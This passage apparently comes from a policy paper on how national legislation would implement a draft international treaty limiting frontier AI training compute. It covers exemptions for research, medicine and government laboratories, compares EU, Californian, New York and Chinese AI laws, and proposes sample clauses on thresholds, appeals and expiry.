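Legal procedure could create a similar gap. The draft requires a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours after the Executive Council orders a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours at an undeclared site and takes account of constitutional rules on searches, but the draft's article on challenge inspections makes no allowance for those rules. If Congress again required a criminal search warrant and the judge took three days to issue it, the United States would miss the deadline even if it had nothing to hide.

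| National law | Does it breach the draft? | Who bears the cost? | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a licence above 10²¹ | No | Small research teams | None directly |
| Omits the medical presumption and the protection of data | Probably not | The hospital, its patients and companies with secrets | Indirect, through lawsuits and resistance |
| Exempts government laboratories | Yes, once a laboratory exceeds the limit or refuses inspection | The other parties | No assurance about those laboratories |

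The other parties have a strong reason to object to the third law but almost none to object to the first. They would therefore tend to correct exemptions that are too wide and overlook those that are too narrow.

### The laws an agreement would join

Legislators would probably work from existing laws. The European Union, China and some American states already regulate advanced AI, and their laws contain exemptions that suit their own purposes.

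| Law | What it covers | Research | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems and general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Excludes models made and used only for scientific research, and most work before release | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| California, SB 53 | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No broad exemption for universities | Leaves lawful federal activity out of "catastrophic risk" |
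| New York, RAISE Act | The same models as in California | Exempts academic research on AI at the state's universities | Covers only nongovernmental developers |
| China, interim measures of 2023 | Generative AI services offered to the public | Excludes developers that offer no such service | Does not reach internal use |

The EU also exempts open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, unless a model poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, so the Commission may learn of the model before training ends.

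Most of these rules apply when a model is released or used. That makes sense for protecting consumers, but a limit on training has to apply earlier. A Chinese company that trains an enormous model and never offers it to the public falls outside the 2023 measures. If the EU or China added an international training limit to its existing law without widening that law's scope, much of the activity the agreement targets would be exempt.

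The American exemptions would matter more if the threshold were lower. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions. These exemptions have little effect today because a university would need about 11,600 H100s, costing roughly $360 million at 2025 prices, to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If Congress borrowed the text for a federal statute but replaced 10²⁶ with the draft's 10²⁴, a university could reach the limit with 116 chips, for about $3.6 million. The statute would let it continue past that limit, which would put the United States in breach of the agreement.

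The definition of a covered model would cause a similar problem. Both state laws regulate only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for general use. A model trained solely on medical scans probably isn't one, so the hospital would benefit from that definition. But the draft limits the training of any AI model, so a state that kept the narrower definition would not fully implement the draft.

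The way these laws count operations could have the opposite effect. The California definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task. New York's definition does the same. The draft counts fine-tuning as a separate run. Suppose a small company uses only 10²⁰ operations to adapt DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ to train. The draft does not restrict this. If a national law added the two figures and banned everything above 10²⁴, the company might commit an offence as soon as it began fine-tuning. A court could decide that only the original developer's work counts towards the total, but the wording does not clearly exclude the harsher reading.

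Both states let developers protect trade secrets by blacking out parts of the documents they must publish, provided they explain the reason where possible and keep the full version for five years. This is sensible for a public website. But if an implementing law extended the same right to reports for the technical body, a developer could black out its training method. Inspectors would then be unable to compare it with the list of approved techniques, which could defeat verification as effectively as an exemption.

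One safeguard is weaker in New York's law than in California's. In California, officials who pass reports to other parts of government "shall strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. In New York, the office "may consider, at its discretion" the same risks. Elsewhere the two texts match almost word for word, so New York's drafters evidently worked from California's wording and chose a softer version, perhaps to allow more freedom to share warnings. They left a company's protection to official discretion without any treaty or foreign pressure.

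These are state laws, whereas an agreement would bind the whole country, so Congress would more likely write a federal statute. State AI laws may not last until then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order by President Trump that sets out several ways to challenge them. Even so, drafters in Congress would have few American texts to copy other than these state laws.

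### How exemptions changed during drafting

When legislators revised these laws, they mostly reduced duties and widened exemptions. China's draft measures of April 2023 covered research and development as well as services offered to the public. The final version, three months later, excluded developers that do not serve the public. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no general exemption for research. The member states' governments and the European Parliament added one, and Parliament also pressed for the open-source exemption.

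California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and appointed a group of experts to propose a replacement. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the resulting bill, SB 53, "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". SB 53 relies on requiring developers to publish information.

New York's legislature passed a tougher law in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes its ban on releasing any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes, and the amended version, which applies from January 2027, drops the ban. According to the National Law Review, she also persuaded legislators to replace thresholds based on computing costs with one based on revenue. The heaviest duties now fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

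Some changes made New York's law stricter. It originally defined a serious disaster as one causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the threshold is now just over 50. Developers must also report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days. But overall, the changes clearly made the law milder, which is the opposite of what happened to the rules on morphine.

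None of these legislators was implementing a treaty limit on AI, so *c* in the earlier calculation, the loss from being too lax, was close to zero for them as far as other states were concerned. They could exempt whomever they liked without a foreign government accusing them of cheating. They would lose that freedom under an agreement, so the direction of their past changes is a weak guide to what they would do then.

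### Would the companies protect the exceptions?

One objection to the comparison with morphine or toxin research is that frontier AI has much richer defenders. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governance could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because no university, start-up or open-source group could afford a frontier training run. Companies of that size read bills before parliament votes on them. Finke (2026) expects in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that firms will work hard to meet any condition for loosening the limits, whether or not doing so serves the condition's purpose.

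On this view, exceptions would be more likely to widen than to disappear, and some past cases fit this prediction. American chemical companies won a right to compensation for losses from inspections. Google and other large companies helped security researchers change the Wassenaar controls. The recent history of the American state laws also fits.

But Belfield's short list of companies depends on a threshold of about 10²⁶ operations. The draft requires approval starting at 10²² operations, ten thousand times lower. At that level the law covers hospitals, universities and small firms, whose position is closer to the toxin researcher's than to Google's.

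The large companies might not defend these groups. They would care mainly about the upper limit, their trade secrets and the right to keep running existing models. Having to get a licence for small runs would hardly affect them and might slow down a competitor. Finke also notes that some actors may spend money to keep an agreement in place after AI has become safe to develop. A company with a profitable older model could be one of them.

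Legislators have sometimes protected small developers anyway. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These laws are evidence against expecting every small exception to vanish. But they have a very high threshold, so legislators could spare small companies without making a risky judgement about which of them were safe.

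Lobbying would most likely widen the exceptions that matter to large companies and do little for the others. American law on digital locks developed in roughly this way. It protects copyright owners with a broad ban on breaking the locks, while most other people who want an exemption have to petition for one every three years.

### Could strictness be justified?

A mistaken morphine prescription harms a few people, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single violation of the agreement could kill everyone. They argue for cautious limits because nobody can reliably predict how much training would produce a dangerous model. A parliament that requires a licence for training above 10²¹ FLOP could say it is applying the same reasoning.

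The earlier test for keeping an exception, (1 − *p*)*v* > *pc*, shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. Let *p* be the chance that a small run causes a disaster, *c* the harm from that disaster, and *v* the value of the run. If *p* is one in a billion and *c* is a trillion times *v*, then *pc* is a thousand times *v*, and the parliament should forbid the run. If *p* is instead one in ten trillion, *pc* is a tenth of *v*, and the parliament should allow it. No one can measure probabilities this small, so the result depends on the value assumed for *p*. A parliament that relied on this calculation could also end up forbidding runs of 10²⁰ or 10¹⁹.

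A low national threshold also adds little safety by itself. A team that cannot get a licence at home may carry out the same run abroad, and a dangerous model would threaten every country wherever it was trained. If runs of 7 × 10²¹ operations are too dangerous to leave alone, the parties should lower the threshold in the agreement. A stricter national law would do more good in the United States or China, which have much of the world's computing capacity and many of the people who might discover a more efficient method.

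Strict national laws have often failed to reach the conduct they were meant to prevent. A country that banned only listed chemicals could imprison a ricin researcher while leaving someone who released chlorine in a station unpunished. Laws that made morphine hard to prescribe did not stop heroin smuggling. The risk of catastrophe is a much stronger reason to restrict the exempt laboratory, which can pass 10²⁴ operations in six days, than to restrict eight chips and a tumour detector.

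### Could the technical body apply the exceptions itself?

Under the draft, an international technical body can grant exceptions for fields such as medicine, but either the United States or China can veto them. If the exceptions applied directly inside each country, a badly drafted national law might not matter much.

The EU offers some support for this idea. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies in every member state without transposition, and the European Commission supervises the general-purpose models. National parliaments therefore cannot omit the open-source exemption for these models by failing to copy it into national law. But this works because EU law takes precedence over national law and companies can challenge the Commission in court. The draft has neither feature. It requires each state to set up a domestic agency and pass whatever statutes it needs to penalise forbidden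 research, so a person's ability to rely on an exception would again depend on how national drafters write the law.

International bodies have also struggled to make exceptions work inside a country. The INCB wants patients to have more morphine, but it cannot make a ministry submit a higher estimate or a doctor write a prescription. A central body can also override a national exception instead of protecting it. The African regional patent office ARIPO, for example, grants patents on medicines for countries whose own laws exclude medicines from patenting.

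National statutes would also lag behind the body's decisions. Finke expects an agreement to raise its limits in steps as AI becomes safer. Suppose the parties raise the threshold for approval from 10²² to 10²³, but a statute still contains the old number. The hospital's run of 5 × 10²² would no longer need approval under the agreement but would still need a licence at home, much as Burundi's patent law kept a deadline that the WTO had extended. A statute could also lag behind a tighter limit. The draft lets the Director-General lower a threshold immediately for thirty days in an emergency. California's procedure for updating its definitions is a yearly recommendation to the legislature, so under a similar statute the emergency might end before the national law changed.

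Belfield proposes a middle course, in which an international agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to carry out their duties, but it could also recreate the problem with the rules on charities. A government could lose its chip supply over a gap in its law but would risk nothing by requiring licences for tumour detectors, so it would have good reason to choose the lower trigger. The effect on research would depend on whether the agency's inspectors also marked countries down for being too strict.

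## How could an AI agreement be written so that its exceptions survive?

The draft by Scher and colleagues would not stop a parliament from making university teams apply for a licence before every small training run. The most direct remedy is to make states promise more, but other clauses could help against careless drafting, one-sided reviewers and outdated thresholds. The sample clauses below are invented, though most use a method already tried in a treaty.

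### From "may" to "shall"

Under Article IV of the draft, states and organisations "may conduct training runs" below 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, without international approval. A version that binds national legislators could read:

> *Each Party shall permit training runs below the Monitored Threshold. It shall not require a licence, approval or prior notice for such a run because of the amount of computation it uses.*
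>
> *Runs that the same person, or people acting together, carry out on the same model count as one run. This article does not protect Banned Research.*
>
> *A Party may require the owners of AI chips to register them.*

A parliament that required a licence for the university team's tumour detector would now put the state in breach. It could no longer leave out the permission if another law restricted such runs, and it could not replace the licence with a duty to give notice and wait.

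The words "because of the amount of computation" stop a government from keeping the licence requirement by calling it consumer protection. They do not affect ordinary law, so the team must still follow the rules on patients' data.

The second paragraph closes a loophole that the duty would otherwise create. Someone could reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations by training one model in 200 successive runs of 5 × 10²¹, without any run passing 10²². Under the original permission, a careful state could stop this with its own law. Once the state has to permit small runs, the agreement itself must add them up. The total includes only the person's own work, so a small company that adapts DeepSeek-R1 does not have to count the operations that DeepSeek used.

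Countries may fail to enact an exception even when a treaty requires it. By early 2020, most countries outside the EU that had joined the Marrakesh Treaty had not passed its required exception.

### Which exceptions can be compulsory?

A compulsory exception does little harm to verification if it removes nothing that inspectors rely on. Under the draft, inspectors do not review runs below 10²² FLOP, so they lose nothing when a state has to stop licensing those runs. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines only technical feasibility, requires verification of all computing capacity above whatever threshold an agreement sets. An exception for a particular type of owner, such as an army or a university, would leave some of that capacity unchecked.

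Small clusters are a harder case. Eight clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to stay outside the declared facilities, have 128 chips between them. At half capacity they could together perform 10²⁴ operations in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{128 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5} \approx 7.8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 90 days, if slow connections cost them nothing. The draft forbids linking clusters in this way, but somebody has to notice. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect cheats to spread a prohibited run over many sites, and think that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

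This is why the sample clause lets states register chips. A register could reveal that one buyer had acquired eight sets, and it burdens an honest owner much less than a licence because she does not have to wait for approval. It would not catch eight buyers working together, which is a reason to keep the unmonitored clusters small.

A general exception for research cannot be compulsory either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives decentralised training methods as an example of research that governments might ban because it would endanger verification. A clause protecting all research would protect a student working on those methods. The agreement could instead protect research that uses methods already on the approved list for named applications, such as diagnosing disease. A doctor who invented a better method would have to seek approval before using it.

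| Exception or safeguard | Could it be compulsory? | What verification still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Yes | A rule that adds up split runs |
| Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents | Yes, as a freedom from licences | A register of chips and a ban on linking clusters |
| Confidential handling of data and code | Yes, for ministries as well as inspectors | Supervised access |
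| Research on named applications | Yes, with approved methods | Power to ban methods that weaken verification |
| Medical models above 10²² FLOP | Only a right to a prompt decision with reasons | Access to the code and the approval of inspectors |
| Retraining a large model to test for dangers | Only a right to apply | Supervision, because the same retraining can improve the model |
| Military and intelligence data centres | No, though inspectors can use less intrusive methods | Proof of what the chips are doing, or that they are off |

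Safeguards can become stronger as the technology improves. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready yet. An agreement could therefore start with on-site inspections and require a switch to a less intrusive method once it gives the same assurance. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its inspectorate to work in the least intrusive manner consistent with its objectives. The two sides would probably argue over when a new method was good enough.

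### A ceiling on national restrictions

Compulsory exceptions protect only the conduct that negotiators thought of. An upper limit on national law also covers restrictions that nobody foresaw:

> *A law that gives effect to this Agreement shall not restrict AI training, research or use more than the Agreement's purpose requires. A Party that adopts a stricter measure than the Agreement provides shall send the technical body its reasons within 48 hours.*

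The International Health Regulations of 2005 work similarly. A state may go further than the World Health Organization advises to keep out a disease, but it may not restrict travel more than reasonably available alternatives would, and it must justify significant restrictions. In 2020 many governments closed their borders against the WHO's advice, and the organisation could do little more than ask them to reconsider. The duty to give reasons is modest, but in an AI agreement it would at least require an official who lowers a threshold out of fear of blame to explain the choice.

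People who mainly fear evasion have good reason to oppose a ceiling. A government that decided 10²² was too high would have to allow runs it considered dangerous until the United States and China agreed to lower the number. Each protected category also gives cheats a way to disguise prohibited work as permitted, and the likely cheats include states with skilled intelligence services.

People who fear abuse of power can point to the governments that used standards on terrorist financing against charities. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse parts of their draft, such as tracking researchers and centralising AI infrastructure. They reply that the present course is riskier, because one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. To guard against misuse, they suggest narrow powers, multilateral controls and transparency. The draft firmly protects whistleblowers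 but does much less to limit how a government treats other researchers. For example, it requires penalties to be proportionate, but the commentary adds that they may need to be severe.

These two groups are largely worried about different conduct. Evasion that matters involves many chips or new methods, while excessive restriction is most likely to hurt small teams, patients and individual researchers. A ceiling that applied only to runs below the threshold, to penalties and to the handling of data would give the second group much of what it wants without taking much from the first. States could be as strict as they liked above the threshold.

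The disagreement would matter in practice if algorithms improved so much that small runs became dangerous. The agreement could let a state suspend the protection for thirty days, but require it to publish its reasons and bar it from renewing the suspension alone. This matches the Director-General's emergency power over thresholds. After the thirty days, a worried state would still depend on Washington and Beijing.

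Governments may refuse any ceiling on how strict national AI laws can be. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He might object less to a ceiling than to the rest of the agreement, since his own executive order challenges the AI laws of American states. But he would probably object to an international body telling Congress that its statute was too strict. Finke also expects a state to be more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Negotiators who cannot get a binding ceiling could put it in an optional protocol, or keep only the duty to give reasons.

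### A statute in the annex

Some exceptions disappear because a small ministry has no one to draft them. The parties could write the statute themselves:

> *Each Party shall enact the provisions in Annex A. It may depart from them only where Annex B allows.*

The 1930 Geneva convention on bills of exchange did exactly this. Its first annex contains a uniform law that the parties promised to introduce, and its second lists the points on which they may differ. For AI, the annex should put the exception inside the offence, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does in its definition of a weapon:

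> *A person who knowingly carries out a training run above the Monitored Threshold without approval commits an offence. A run has approval if it falls under an exception that the technical body has granted.*

A legislator who copied the offence would then copy the exception too, unless they deleted it. The draft already leaves many details to annexes, so it would not be unusual to put them there.

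Every country that copies an annexed statute also copies its mistakes, and the UN's model drug laws show that an expert template can be stricter than its treaty. An annexed statute also suits some legal systems better than others. Britain and the United States, whose law on bills of exchange was different, stayed out of the Geneva system. A compulsory annex might therefore keep out countries that an AI agreement needs as members, while an optional one would mostly help countries that lack drafters.

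### Reviewers who look for both kinds of error

If the technical body criticised only lax laws, governments would learn to be strict, as FATF's reviews of rules on charities suggest. A clause could require it to look in both directions:

> *For each Party, the technical body shall publish a list of laws that allow what this Agreement prohibits and a list of laws that restrict what this Agreement protects.*

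The drug convention, as amended in 1972, requires the INCB to try both to limit drugs to the amount that medicine and science need and to ensure that this amount is available. The board reports on shortages of morphine as well as on illegal trade, but decades of such reports have not ended the shortages.

The AI draft would allow this kind of review. Every three years, a conference would assess whether the parties were achieving the preamble's purposes, which include preserving access to the benefits of AI. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues also mention the risk that overzealous actors could impose misguided restrictions for little or no benefit.

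The draft lacks a suitable response to over-implementation. If its Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. These measures fit a state that hides a training run, but taking chips away from a country that licenses its researchers too strictly would only hurt those researchers further. The council also decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. For over-implementation, a published finding that national courts could take into account would be more useful than a sanction.

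### Exceptions that the technical body grants

For the hospital that needs 5 × 10²² operations, the main danger is a second permission at home, on stricter terms than the first. The agreement could rule that out:

> *The technical body shall decide on each application within 30 days and give written reasons for a refusal. No Party shall require a further licence, because of the computation used, for a run that the technical body has approved.*

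The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, decide together which uses are essential enough to continue for a time. For years they exempted the propellants in asthma inhalers as essential. But governments had to nominate the uses, so patients depended on their own government to request the exemption.

International administration prevents national drafters from carelessly omitting exceptions, but it concentrates power. Either American or Chinese inspectors could still refuse the hospital's run, and the hospital could not then turn to a more lenient national authority for approval. The clause also prevents states from being stricter above the threshold, so people who fear evasion might accept it only for a few kinds of model.

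A missed deadline should not lead to automatic approval, since a developer could flood the office with applications and wait. The Director-General could take over the decision instead. The default can be more generous where mistakes are easier to correct. The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, but not for sales of chip-making equipment. Chips typically last only a few years, whereas a factory could supply a state long after that state had left the agreement.

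### A right of appeal

Only states can bring complaints under the draft's dispute procedure, and they have little reason to do so for a foreign tumour researcher. Researchers may ask the technical body whether their work is restricted, but the draft sets no deadline for an answer. A stronger version would be:

> *A person whose application a national authority or the technical body refuses, or whose facility it inspects, may appeal to an independent panel. The panel shall decide within 60 days. An appeal does not suspend an order to stop a training run.*
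>
> *No Party shall punish a person for research that the technical body has told her in writing is lawful.*

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets companies with deep-sea mining contracts take certain disputes with the International Seabed Authority to a special chamber of judges. The chamber may not replace the authority's discretion with its own. A similar limit would suit a panel that hears disputes under an AI agreement. It could decide that an inspector had copied data unlawfully or that an official had ignored the medical exception, but not that a model was safe.

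Appeals would also help large companies, which can afford more of them than a university can. Patent holders in Colombia used legal procedures to delay compulsory licences, and an AI company could try the same against an order to stop training. The sample clause therefore keeps the order in force during the appeal. Appeals would make confidentiality harder to protect too, because the judges would have to see the code or the intelligence behind an inspection. If the evidence came from a spy, the state that supplied it might prefer to drop the case.

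### Thresholds that move

An agreement needs a way to lower a protected threshold that has become dangerous and to raise one that has become too low to be useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes AI chips with built-in mechanisms that enforce agreed rules. It recommends lowering the size limit for clusters without such chips if oversight works badly and raising it if oversight works well. It also predicts constant renegotiation, because a country that makes its own chips could start producing them without the mechanisms.

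> *The Parties shall review the thresholds every year. National law shall refer to the thresholds in force and shall not restate them as numbers. Nobody commits an offence under a lowered threshold until the Party has published it.*

This would avoid the problem with the fixed date in Burundi's patent law. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for the international half. If its parties fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adjust the limits on chemicals it already controls, and the change binds every party about six months later without new ratifications.

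Six months is too slow for an emergency in AI. But under the draft's immediate changes, a parliament would be letting a foreign official decide overnight what counts as a crime at home, and some constitutions may not allow that. To avoid this, the parliament could keep the criminal penalty for runs above the old threshold. For runs above only the emergency threshold, it could provide for an order to stop and a fine for ignoring it.

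### Amendment and exit

Even a compulsory exception lasts only as long as the article that contains it. Under the draft, an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China could delete the protection for small runs in every country, while the other parties could only make recommendations. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes technical changes easier than amendments, and an AI agreement could use that distinction to protect exceptions:

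> *An amendment that narrows a protected exception takes effect only if two-thirds of the Parties approve it.*

This rule would not apply to emergency changes to the thresholds, because otherwise a minority of states could keep a dangerous method legal. The two leading powers might still reject the rule, since the draft keeps the number of decision-makers small so that decisions are quick.

National restrictions can also outlast the agreement. Finke surveyed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the START treaty on nuclear arms and several others, and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave. For AI, he recommends an agreement that ends after five years. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and if the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or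 let it end. But a licensing law that a parliament passed in the first year would stay in force after the agreement ended, unless the parliament repealed it.

> *A restriction that a Party adopted only to implement this Agreement ends when the Agreement ends, unless the Party's legislature votes to keep it.*

If national controls expire automatically, those who want to keep them have to act. Automatic expiry could also remove controls in many countries on the same day. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, and automatic expiry of national controls would make that easier. A transition of about a year for runs above 10²⁴ would reduce the risk without keeping small teams under licence.

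Withdrawal gives a state much less leverage over exceptions. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Finke proposes four months, roughly as long as one frontier data centre took to build, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. He would drop the withdrawal clause if there were no such outsider. A government might threaten to leave over access to its military laboratories, but it seems unlikely to give up its data centres because another country requires licences for tumour detectors.
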